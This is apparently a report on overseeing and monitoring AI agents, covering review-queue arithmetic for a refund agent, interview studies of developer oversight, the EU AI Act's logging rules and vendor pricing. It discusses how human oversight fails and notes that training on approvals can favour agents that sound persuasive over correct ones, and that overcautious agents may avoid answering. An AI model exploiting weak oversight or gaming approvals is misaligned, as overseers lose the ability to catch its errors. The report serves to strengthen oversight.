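| A judge with fewer false alarms | 189 | 16 hours | 11 minutes |
| A narrow rule that finds half the faults | 60 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| No check: people read every run | 10,000 | 833 hours | 500 minutes |

If the shop had only one reviewer, that person could read 96 alerts in eight hours, and the queue would grow by 489 a day. After five days, 2,445 alerts would be waiting. A reviewer who took the oldest first would need about 25 more working days to reach the newest. The shop would do better to review large and recent payments first, since it may still be able to recover those.

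Reviewers could also hurry. At one minute each, 585 alerts would take less than ten hours, but a minute may be too short to compare an order with a customer's message. Hurrying would also look harmless. Because 85% of the alerts are false, a reviewer who dismissed them all would usually be right but would find no wrong refunds.

Approvals can take much less time if the shop limits them to risky actions. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily runs include a refund above £100, and an employee needs two minutes to check each one. The checks would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, and the employee would see each request before the shop pays the refund. Smaller refunds would still go through unchecked.

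How much review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Artefact imagines a credit agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, gets 1% wrong because of bad customer data, and loses an average of €2,000 on each error. That comes to €200,000 a day, so 49 hours of review would be worth paying for if it prevented even a small part of the loss. A shop whose typical mistake costs £20 could lose at most £2,000 a day from 100 faulty runs, and might reasonably prefer the narrow rule.

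### How developers oversee coding agents

Most companies can't review everything their agents do, so it matters how people choose what to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used coding agents several times a week. All three researchers list Microsoft, which sells coding agents, as their affiliation, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company.

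The study describes four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance.** Developers set permissions and write lasting instructions before they give the agent a task. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another simply used the default settings.
- **Planning together.** The developer and the agent agree on a plan, often after several revisions. Developers also split the work into small pieces that they can test separately.
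- **Monitoring during the run.** Developers watch the agent's actions or reasoning and interrupt if necessary.
- **Review afterwards.** Developers read the code, run tests and ask for corrections.

The developers rarely monitored agents during a run, and most never made a point of reading the agents' reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening midway didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

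Developers discussed reviewing the work afterwards more than any other form. It was hard because they had to understand code they hadn't written, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, and the refund run shows how each one could fail.

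| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | How it could fail in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of what the agent did | One developer looked at the plan and the result, and ignored the steps between them | "Find the order and refund it" is a good plan, but the agent refunded the wrong order |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct | One would stop reading the code if the tests were good enough | A test that checks only whether a refund took place would pass |
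| Skim for signs of trouble | One glanced at the agent's summary and the names of new functions | "Your refund has been processed" looks fine |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier | A new employee may not know which product the customer means |

The second shortcut is reasonable only if the tests cover what matters, and several developers said it depended on the quality of the tests. The third shortcut can save time on low-risk work, but it is likely to miss silent failures.

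Interviews with 17 people can show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many mistakes they let through. The developers were experienced users at mostly well-resourced companies, and today's agents can take on much longer tasks than the ones they described. The developers also started the runs themselves and could usually reject bad code before anyone used it. The shop's employees would supervise thousands of runs that customers started, so they would depend even more on limits set in advance.

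### Whether agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people become worse at oversight as they use agents. Good oversight takes attention, knowledge of the work and a willingness to question what the agent proposes. Current agents produce more text than a person can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Overseers also do less of the underlying work themselves, so their skills fade. When a rare and serious failure occurs, they are poorly prepared for it. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

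The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, so if tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals can favour agents that sound confident. The shop could create a small version of this problem without training a model, by keeping whichever prompt led employees to approve the most refunds. That might select for persuasive explanations rather than correct refunds.

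The evidence is strongest for the individual parts of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, including findings that people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay isn't the same as supervising an agent. Their evidence about agents comes largely from developers' own accounts and from the 17 interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, so the two papers aren't independent. A direct test would measure whether people who supervise agents for months miss more mistakes over time. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on such effects in different workplaces.

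The best reply is that the problem is poor tools, which companies can improve. People approve too quickly because they see too many requests with too little relevant information. They may do well if they have fewer decisions to make and can see the evidence. The review figures support this, since cutting the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% reduces the daily review load from 49 hours to 16.

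Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are changes to tools. But they answer that explanations can also mislead people, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long shift. This seems right, but it makes their conclusion less bleak, because how well people oversee agents would then depend on design and working conditions, and a company can do a good deal to improve both.

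One of their proposals would suit the refund run well. The employee would see the customer's message and the two orders, choose an order, and only then see the agent's choice. An employee who picked the headphones would notice at once that the agent had picked the laptop. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

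The shop could also plant known mistakes among the approval requests, with the payment disabled, to see whether employees catch them. Giving each reviewer two a day would produce 20 results per person after ten working days, enough to notice someone who misses half. The paper suggests responding to missed mistakes with a break, a change of task or more training. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. Regularly handling refunds without the agent would help staff keep the knowledge they need.

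### Who should own the work

Although Artefact wants business staff to own supervision, it expects IT to keep responsibility for costs, security and infrastructure. It also expects several departments to share supervision of one agent. Operations staff might check accuracy, a compliance or ethics team might check tone and policy, and security staff might look for attacks. Leo Wang, a data protection officer at Louis Vuitton China, told Artefact that his organisation already had logs, traces and dashboards, and that the hardest part was listing every risk and deciding who owned it.

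The refund team knows that headphones don't cost £600, but it probably couldn't diagnose a database timeout. An on-call engineer could disconnect the agent at three in the morning without knowing whether a refund was correct. So it makes sense for the refund team to set the approval limits and judge the cases, and for IT to maintain the records and the stop button. Both teams should be allowed to press the button without asking permission, because the agent will keep paying refunds while an engineer waits for a manager to wake up.

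Business ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the department that saves money by using the agent may not want to slow it down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the outputs they approve, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. But Artefact warns that too much caution can make an agent avoid answering in case it breaks a policy. This is one reason Artefact wants business owners to weigh the risks against the benefits.

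### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets rules on logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that only handles refunds would normally fall outside these categories, but one that screens job applicants would probably be covered.

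The rules don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas above. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that keeps redesigning its agent may find it hard to rely on this exemption.

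The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is usually both, so building in-house brings extra duties.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely |
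| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and significant changes and to monitor the system in use. For most systems, it doesn't list the fields to log or mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning. But for remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use, the matching data and the people who verified the result.

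Default settings could break the retention rule. UiPath's default of 90 days would be too short for a company that relied on UiPath's traces as the required logs. LangSmith's 180 days would also fall one to four days short, because six months is 181 to 184 days. Data protection law can change the required period, so a company should settle it with a lawyer before the agent goes live.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" while it is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the requirement assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. They also argue that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures.

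### What a trace can prove

A complete trace is good evidence of what an agent did in a particular run. If a recruitment agent rejected an applicant, the trace could show which documents it read, what it concluded and which tool it called. A complete trace is also good evidence that the system records events, and retained traces can help a company show that it kept its logs for long enough.

A trace doesn't prove that anyone could have intervened. An entry such as "approved by J. Smith, 14:02" shows only that someone used Smith's account to approve the decision. Smith may have seen a one-line summary, had 200 other requests waiting, or lacked the authority to refuse. To support a claim of effective oversight, the company should also record what the screen displayed, how long the request was open and what the reviewer decided. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing cases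 where people override a system. If reviewers never override an agent known to make mistakes, they are probably not checking its work.

The stop button needs a separate test. A company could run a drill in which someone stops a test agent midway through a task, then record how long the stop took, which actions still went through and whether the work ended in a safe state. For the shop's agent, the drill should include a refund that the harness has already sent but the payment service hasn't yet confirmed. If the harness stops without checking whether the refund went through, an employee might send it again.

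## Vendors, costs and the risk of lock-in

A company that buys a monitoring product may find that its supplier has a new owner within a year. Between May 2025 and October 2026, seven companies that sell monitoring for software or AI were acquired. A buyer therefore needs to know how the cost grows with the number of agent runs, and how much work it would lose if it had to leave the supplier.

### The market in late 2026

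In the table, a "console" is a central place where a company lists its agents and controls what they may do.

| Product | Where it began | Owner | Licence | Can customers host it? | What it adds for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Purpose-built | LangChain | Proprietary | Yes, for a fee | Conversation view, judges, proposed fixes |
| Langfuse | Purpose-built | ClickHouse | MIT for the core | Yes, core free | Traces, scores, prompt versions, gateway |
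| Braintrust | Purpose-built | Independent | Proprietary | On enterprise plans | Scoring, experiments, grouping of traces |
| Splunk Agent Observability (formerly Galileo) | Purpose-built | Cisco | Proprietary | Check with Cisco | Evaluations and live guardrails |
| Helicone | Purpose-built | Mintlify | Apache 2.0 | Yes, free | Gateway logs, in maintenance mode |
| OpenLLMetry | Purpose-built | ServiceNow, through Traceloop | Apache 2.0 | It is a code library | Instrumentation that sends spans to other tools |
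| Arize Phoenix | Purpose-built | Dynatrace | Elastic License 2.0 | Yes, free | Local tracing and evaluation |
| Arize AX | MLOps | Dynatrace | Proprietary | Mainly a hosted service | Traces, evaluations, prompt tests |
| Weave | MLOps | CoreWeave, through Weights & Biases | Apache 2.0 library, proprietary server | Yes, for a fee | Traces and comparison of versions |
| MLflow | MLOps | Linux Foundation, with Databricks as main developer | Apache 2.0 | Yes, free | Traces, feedback, judges |
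| Opik | MLOps | Comet | Apache 2.0 | Yes, free | Traces, automated tests, agent optimisation |
| Datadog | DevOps | Independent | Proprietary | No | Agent spans beside application traces |
| Observe | DevOps | Snowflake | Proprietary | No | An AI assistant that investigates faults |
| UiPath Orchestrator | RPA | UiPath | Proprietary | Yes, with fewer agent features | Approvals, schedules, agent traces |
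| AI Control Tower | Console | ServiceNow | Proprietary | Normally no | Inventory and governance of AI systems |
| Agent 365 | Console | Microsoft | Proprietary | No | Registry, agent identities, access rules |
| Gemini Enterprise | Console | Google | Proprietary | No | One place to manage and audit agents |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Console and hosting | Amazon | Proprietary | No | Agent identities, tool gateway, traces in CloudWatch |

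A product's licence matters most if its owner loses interest in it. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone copy, change and sell the software, so another company could continue developing it. Phoenix's licence lets users read and change the code but forbids them to sell it as a hosted service. Dynatrace calls Phoenix open source, but Whiting's term, "source-available", is more accurate. The restriction will hardly affect a company that runs Phoenix on its own server unless it later wants to pay someone else to run it.

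Consoles help a company find out what agents it has, which traces can't do. In a console's registry, the shop could look up which agents hold a key to the payment service, who owns each one and how to cut off its access. But the £600 refund wouldn't change the registry entry, so a console also needs a tracing tool, either separate or built in. ServiceNow chose a built-in tool. According to AI Engineer's *AI Observability and Evaluation*, the technology ServiceNow bought with Traceloop lets AI Control Tower observe agents while they run.

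### Seven acquisitions

Established DevOps monitoring vendors bought only two of the seven companies. Cisco, which owns Splunk, bought Galileo. Dynatrace agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*), and Dynatrace (2026) gives 1 October as the completion date.

The other buyers came from less closely related businesses. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing power for AI, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025. ClickHouse, a database company, bought Langfuse in January 2026, and Snowflake (2026), which sells a data platform, completed its purchase of Observe in February. ServiceNow agreed to buy Traceloop in March. Mintlify, which makes documentation software, bought Helicone the same month. Database and data-platform companies are probably interested because agent traces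 are bulky data that customers want to store and search.

What happened to the products afterwards varied widely. Helicone's customers fared worst. Gottdank (2026), in *Helicone Joins Mintlify*, told them that the service would stay live "for the foreseeable future in maintenance mode", with security updates, bug fixes and support for new models. The team moved to Mintlify to work on other things. That level of support can be enough for a while, but agents change quickly, and a tool that gains no new features will soon suit them badly. Helicone was also a gateway, so its customers' agents send their model calls through it. Customers who leave have to change the address to which every agent sends its calls, whereas a company can switch off an ordinary tracing tool without interrupting any agent's work.

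Clemens, Marc and Max (2026) gave Langfuse's customers more reassurance in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, promising to keep the same roadmap and remain committed to open source and self-hosting. The core is still free to host under the MIT licence, so they have so far kept the part of the promise that outsiders can check. The licence protects customers better than the promise does, because even if ClickHouse changed its plans for future versions, it couldn't withdraw the code it has already released.

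Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports a similar commitment that Weights & Biases customers can still choose their own cloud and model. CoreWeave sells cloud computing, so it has a reason to make its own cloud the most convenient choice even if it never blocks the others.

Some vendors have stayed independent. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) reported LangChain's latest funding in November, and Braintrust raised $80 million in February. Both companies' investors will eventually want to sell their shares, so the companies may not stay independent. But the funding makes either product less likely to go into maintenance mode soon.

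### Whether the families are still distinct

Some of these products are now hard to place in a single family. Arize began by monitoring machine-learning models, added tools for language-model applications, and now belongs to a DevOps vendor. DevOps tools can store prompts and quality scores, and many purpose-built tools accept OpenTelemetry's spans. Nearly all vendors, whatever their family, would tell a buyer that they offer "agent tracing and evaluation".

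The $915 million that Dynatrace spent on Arize is some evidence that a real difference remained between purpose-built products and conventional application monitoring. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026) notes that Arize deals with output quality, hallucinations and drift in behaviour, which conventional monitoring doesn't cover. Dynatrace probably wouldn't have spent that much on features its own engineers could have added in a few months. But its chief executive also named Arize's staff and a wider reach among developers as reasons for the deal, so the price doesn't reflect the technical gap alone.

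Common ownership doesn't integrate two products by itself either. On 1 December 2026, two months after the Arize purchase, Dynatrace described the integration as still to come. In TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, Steve Koelpin, who works on AI observability at a Fortune 50 company, wondered whether Galileo would become a natural part of Splunk after Cisco's purchase or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage".

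The earlier parcel question is a good test for a sales demonstration. The buyer can ask the vendor to start from the agent's wrong answer and trace it to the database timeout. If the presenter has to copy an identifier into a second product, the company would be buying two separate products sold under one name.

The refund is a good test of guardrails. Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, claims that Galileo can intercept prompts and harmful outputs in under 200 milliseconds, which would be fast enough to act before a payment. Lin's examples are prompt attacks, hallucinations and data leaks, not refunds, so the buyer should ask the vendor to add a rule that compares the refund with the customer's message, then check whether the product can hold the payment.

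Buyers can therefore tell less about a product's features from its origin than they used to. The origin can still help them guess which features are newest and need the most testing. These are usually the evaluations in a DevOps tool and the links to databases and servers in a purpose-built tool.

### What vendors charge for

Vendors charge for different units, and each unit gives customers a different way to save money, though most of these ways make mistakes harder to find.

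| Unit | What makes the bill grow | An easy way to save | What the shop could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | More people with access | Leave out the refund team | The readers who know what a correct refund is |
| Host | More machines | Run more agents on each machine | Very little |
| Span | Longer runs and more detailed records | Record fewer steps | The step where the mistake happened |
| Trace | More runs | Keep a sample | Rare mistakes |
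| Gigabyte | Longer prompts and tool results | Leave out the content | The order number and the amount |
| Judge call | More checks and longer texts | Judge only a sample | Silent failures among the other runs |

Langfuse charges roughly by the span. *Billable Units* counts every trace, observation (Langfuse's word for a span) and score as one unit, along with each summary written by the topic-grouping feature. Langfuse's help page on reducing the bill suggests sampling fewer traces or removing observations of little value. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot with simple answers, but when an agent moves money, nobody can be sure in advance which observations have little value.

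LangChain charges for LangSmith by trace and by seat, and counts invited users as well as active ones. Each seat costs $39 a month, so access for 20 people in the refund team would cost $780 a month. This gives a company a reason to restrict LangSmith to a few developers. Langfuse doesn't charge per user on its paid plans.

### Pricing 10,000 runs a day

Suppose the shop's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, each run produces 30 spans, and each span takes up 5 kilobytes.

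10,000 × 30 × 5 kB = 1.5 GB a day, or 45 GB in a 30-day month

That month contains 300,000 traces and 9 million spans. Langfuse counts each trace and each span as one unit, for a total of 9.3 million units. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists an allowance of 100,000 units and a charge of $8 for each further 100,000, before volume discounts. Toolradar's *Langfuse Pricing 2026* (2026) confirmed the prices on 17 November.

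LangSmith's price is harder to establish because sources disagree on the charge for extra traces. LangChain lists $39 per seat, with 10,000 traces included and further traces billed by usage. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)*, a guide from the AI vendor Inference.net, gives $2.50 per 1,000 further traces, but a comparison by Langfuse, a direct competitor, gives $5. The table uses both figures and assumes five seats.

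| Price list | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse Core, 90 days of data | $29 + 92 × $8 | $765 |
| Langfuse Pro, three years of data | $199 + 92 × $8 | $935 |
| LangSmith Plus, price in the June guide | 5 × $39 + 290 × $2.50 | $920 |
| LangSmith Plus, price in Langfuse's comparison | 5 × $39 + 290 × $5 | $1,645 |
| A product that charges an assumed $0.50 per gigabyte | 45 × $0.50 | $22.50 |

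Volume discounts would bring Langfuse's Core price down to about $680. The gigabyte price is an illustration and leaves out any charge for users or machines. The shop would send the same 45 gigabytes in every case, so the comparison still shows how much the price depends on the billing unit.

Run length can change which product costs less. The refund run had only seven steps, so it would count as eight units. If all 300,000 runs were that short, Langfuse Core would cost $213 a month. With 300 spans per run, it would cost $7,245 before discounts. LangSmith's charge for traces would be the same in both cases, provided the runs stayed within its size limits. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer per-span pricing for short customer-service runs and per-trace pricing for long coding runs.

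A price per gigabyte has its own trap. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the prompts grow during a run. Suppose 15 of the 30 spans are model calls, and each prompt is 5 kilobytes longer than the one before. If the shop stores every prompt in full, these spans take up

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 600 kB

The 15 tool calls add 75 kilobytes, bringing the run's total to 675 kilobytes instead of 150. The monthly volume rises from 45 gigabytes to about 200, and so does any bill charged by the gigabyte. A tool that stores only what is new at each step avoids most of this increase, but reviewers then depend on the tool to reconstruct the input the model received.

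Prices also change after a customer signs up. According to the June guide, many older guides still quote LangSmith's former price of $0.50 per 1,000 traces. At that price, the shop's 290,000 extra traces would have cost $145 a month, compared with $725 in June and $1,450 on Langfuse's figure. Longer storage may explain part of the latest difference, since the June guide gives 14 days for ordinary traces and LangChain's documentation gives 180. Langfuse's comparison also lists separate LangSmith charges for products such as Engine and the gateway, so a customer who adopts more of the platform will pay more than the table shows.

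Self-hosting avoids usage charges with some products. Langfuse's free version has none, but LangSmith's self-hosted edition has them. Its AWS Marketplace listing, *LangSmith Agent Engineering Platform (Self-Hosted)*, gives a price of $0.01 per trace. At that price, the shop's 300,000 traces a month would cost $3,000. The listing gives the same price for an agent run and for a "metered usage amount", so the figure may be a billing placeholder, and the shop should ask for a quote.

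Someone also has to update, back up and repair free software. If an engineer costs an assumed $500 a day, about a day and a half of work each month would use up the $765 that the shop saved on Langfuse Core, before counting servers. A small company therefore has little financial reason to host its own traces, but it may have a good reason if it wants to keep customers' messages on its own machines.

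### The cost of judging every run

Recording a run is usually cheaper than having a language model read it. A monthly judging bill is roughly

runs × tokens per run × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

The 150 kilobytes from one run are about 37,500 tokens, at four bytes per token. The shop could send the judge all of this, or a 3,000-token extract with the customer's message, the tool calls and their main results. The prices below are assumptions for models ranging from small to expensive.

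| What the judge reads | $0.10 per million tokens | $1 per million | $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extract | $90 | $900 | $4,500 |
| The whole trace | $1,125 | $11,250 | $56,250 |

These figures exclude the cost of the judge's verdict. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a 100-token verdict costs as much as 500 input tokens.

With the extract and the $1 model, the shop would pay $900 for judging. Langfuse would charge another $24 to store 300,000 scores, so traces and judging together would cost $1,689 on its Core plan. Sending whole traces to the same model would raise the total above $12,000. It is therefore worth some effort to choose the extract well, but it has to include both orders. If it contained only the refund call and the closing message, the judge could not detect that the agent had picked the laptop.

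Monitoring vendors see this cost as a business opportunity. Lin presents Galileo's Luna-2, a family of small models made for evaluation, as a way to check all traffic without paying for judges that use the most advanced models. The price claim is plausible because small models are much cheaper to run. But Lin gives no figures on how many false alerts Luna-2 raises, which could affect the total cost far more than the price of running the models.

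The judge in the earlier example created 49 hours of review a day for staff, which would cost about $44,000 a month at an assumed $30 an hour. Reducing its false alarms from 5% to 1% of sound runs would cut that to about $14,000. If the $5 model achieved this and the $1 model didn't, the shop would spend $3,600 more on judging the extracts by choosing the $5 model, but save nearly $30,000 in staff time.

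By the same arithmetic, a cheap judge can cost more overall. A free judge that wrongly flagged one more sound run in every hundred would raise 99 extra false alerts a day. Reviewing them would cost about $7,400 a month, eight times what the $1 model costs. The shop can find out which case applies by running both judges on a few hundred runs that staff have already labelled.

### One transport format, two vocabularies

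Vendors often describe their products as "OpenTelemetry-compatible". This may mean only that the product accepts spans in OpenTelemetry's transport format, which doesn't specify attribute names. Arize's products use OpenInference, which Arize developed as an alternative to OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name`, for example `chat` | `openinference.span.kind`, for example `LLM` |
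| Model requested or used | `gen_ai.request.model` | `llm.model_name` |
| Tokens in the prompt | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` |
| Messages to the model | One structured list, `gen_ai.input.messages` | A separate numbered attribute for each part of each message |

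Suppose the shop's refund agent produces OpenInference spans, and the shop sends them to a DevOps tool that uses OpenTelemetry's attribute names. The spans arrive in the right tree with the correct times. But a dashboard that adds up `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` may show zero tokens because the spans lack that attribute, and an alert for refunds above £100 that relies on `gen_ai.tool.name` never fires. As with a renamed attribute, neither fault produces an error message.

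A converter can rename most fields. Messages are harder to convert because the converter has to rebuild a list from many separate attributes. Some types of step may exist in only one vocabulary. Someone also has to keep the converter up to date, since OpenTelemetry's names for AI are still changing. A vendor's claim of compatibility may cover only the transport, so a buyer should send a real refund trace to each shortlisted product and check that the amount, order number and tool name appear.

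Shared instrumentation makes it easier to change suppliers, because the code inside the agent can stay. Gazit (2026), in *Traceloop is joining ServiceNow*, writes that IBM, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations adopted OpenLLMetry, and that even Traceloop's competitors built on it. ServiceNow now owns Traceloop, the company behind a library that rival vendors rely on. The licence lets those rivals continue with their own copy if they dislike the library's direction, but each would then have to maintain that copy or agree on a joint one.

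### What moves with a customer

Raw traces are the easiest records to take to a new supplier. The shop can send new spans to both products for a few months, then switch the old one off. Older traces may not be worth importing. Ninety days of the shop's runs come to 27.9 million Langfuse units, which would cost about $2,200 before discounts if Langfuse charged the same for imported traces as for new ones. Those traces take up 135 gigabytes, so the shop could keep them on a laptop and search them there if a customer complained about an old refund.

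Labels are worth more than the traces they belong to because they take staff time to produce. Spending five minutes labelling each of 500 runs takes almost 42 hours. A label such as "wrong order" normally refers to a trace or span by its identifier. If the new product assigns its own identifiers on import, the labels may no longer match any trace or span. The shop can avoid this by storing its own run identifier with each label.

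A team can usually keep its test sets after a move, as plain files of inputs and expected outputs. But the files don't include the test payment service or the code that resets the orders between tests. An expected output may also follow one framework's format for tool calls, so the same correct refund could fail the test after the move.

A judge may score runs differently after a move to a new product, even with the same settings. The shop can copy the question, the scale and the threshold, which are mostly text, but the new product may add its own hidden instructions or use a different model. A judge that depends on a vendor's private model, such as Luna-2, may not be available elsewhere. If the share of flagged runs falls from 5% to 3% in the month of the move, nobody can tell whether the agent improved or the new judge is more lenient. Running both judges on the same labelled runs before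 the old contract ends would show whether the new one is more lenient.

Some features tie the agent itself to the supplier. An agent that fetches its prompt from Langfuse at the start of each run needs a code change before the team can switch suppliers. An agent built on LangGraph stores its checkpoints in LangGraph's format, so replays from a chosen step won't work in a product that can't read that format.

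LangChain's main sales argument is that LangSmith, unlike the large clouds and AI laboratories, doesn't lock customers into any model, cloud or ecosystem (Bort, *AI agent startup LangChain hits $3B valuation*). The claim is fair for models and clouds, which matters to a company that expects to change either. But a customer who relies on LangSmith's review queues, LangGraph's checkpoints and Engine's fixes can still become dependent on LangChain.

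Snowflake makes a similar case for Observe, which it plans to base on OpenTelemetry and Apache Iceberg, an open format for large data tables. Other database software can read Iceberg tables, so customers should be able to access their telemetry without Observe. But Observe's AI assistant works from a graph that links logs, metrics and traces, and customers may not be able to move that graph to another product, even if the tables are in an open format.

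These limits are cheapest to discover during the trial. The shop could label 20 refund runs in one product, export everything and load it into a competing product. If the £600 refund arrives with its amount and its "wrong order" label, and the old version of the agent still fails the copied test, the shop can move its most valuable records.

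## Which tools organisations use and how satisfied they are

Few of the many available surveys show which products companies chose and whether they are happy with them. Two interview-based studies describe what companies do, and IBM asked a small group of practitioners whether their tools meet their needs. Most of the larger surveys come from companies that sell monitoring.

### What companies told Artefact

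For a study published in June 2025, Artefact's consultants interviewed 14 enterprises and five of Artefact's own staff, and also spoke to companies that make supervision tools. Many of the enterprises relied on existing tools or were experimenting with custom builds while they looked for a lasting solution. The existing tools included DataOps tools, which monitor data as it moves between systems.

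The study reports only "many", not how many companies used each family of tools, so the number extending an RPA platform could be three of the 14 or ten. It also doesn't measure satisfaction.

Artefact's two main judgements are that existing practices give a head start and that relying on them too long confines agents to narrow workflows. These are compatible because an organisation that already has an owner for every system and a rota for incidents can keep both when it replaces its alerting tool.

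Several of the problems that interviewees described had little to do with which tool they used. Many incidents began with the documents that agents read. An employee usually opens files on a subject she knows and may notice that one is out of date, but an agent can find a file that nobody in the conversation knew existed. If the shop's agent found a returns policy from 2022 on a shared drive, any of the tool families could record that it had read the file, but none would detect that the policy had since changed.

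Interviewees also complained that correct answers to test against were hard to collect. Experts disagreed with one another and left out details that seemed too obvious to mention. A company with this problem could be disappointed even with an excellent evaluation product, because the product would have nothing reliable to compare the agent's answers with.

Artefact is a consultancy, and its recommendations (a company-wide framework, a standard set of tools, more training for business staff) are the kind of work it sells. Tool makers also had a large part in the study, which thanks six people from enterprises by name and eight from companies that make AI tools, including Google, Microsoft, Giskard and Weights & Biases. It profiles many of their products, mostly in flattering terms, and suggests that companies could build their first agents on a managed platform such as Google's Vertex AI or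 Microsoft's Copilot Studio until common standards emerge. That may be sensible for a company with no tools at all, but buyers should know that both vendors contributed to the study.

### What teams with working agents do

The best academic evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 questionnaire responses between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. They had no single product to promote, but IBM, which sells monitoring products, employs two of them and was one of several technology companies that provided funding.

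Of the 20 teams interviewed for the study, 17 had built their agents in-house, meaning that they called the model directly instead of using a framework such as LangGraph. This does not show that they built their own monitoring tools, because a team can write its own agent and still send the spans to Datadog or Langfuse. None of the 47 questions in the study's questionnaire is about which monitoring tool a team uses or how satisfied the team is with it.

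About 61% of questionnaire respondents with deployed agents used an outside framework for their agent code, though fewer than 30 people answered that question. The interviewed teams more often wrote their own, possibly because three-quarters of them worked at large or well-established organisations, which can more easily maintain their own code.

The interviewed teams gave three reasons for writing their own code. They needed to connect the agent closely to their company's systems, some had security policies that banned certain outside libraries, and an agent's basic loop is simple to write. The first two reasons could also apply to monitoring, since such a policy might also rule out a vendor's tracing library. The third is a weaker argument for building a monitoring system, because storing and searching millions of spans is much more work than writing a loop.

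### People still do much of the checking

Pan and colleagues asked which methods gave teams confidence in their agents' output. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of people.

| Method | Respondents, out of 31 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation | 23 | 74% |
| LLM judge or another model-based check | 16 | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 13 | 42% |
| Both human and model-based evaluation | 12 | 39% |

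The paper's abstract describes the 74% as teams that depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick every method they used, so their answers don't show which one they relied on most. The figure shows that people took part in evaluating 23 of the 31 systems. Some of them may have done so only before release, since the category includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

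The sample is also small, at 31 answers. The question came in an optional second part of the questionnaire, which most people with deployed agents didn't complete. The respondents weren't a random sample of all teams, and even if they had been, 31 answers would only narrow the true share to between about 57% and 86%.

The interviews make the result more believable. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review its judgments. Some teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response, then had experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

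Formal testing was less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The other five built their own sets, four of them drawing on existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams also had to wait a long time to find out whether their agent's output was correct. One team that automated insurance work learned of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. No monitoring product can shorten that wait, but a trace would help the team investigate the mistake afterwards.

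### Narrow agents may be a choice

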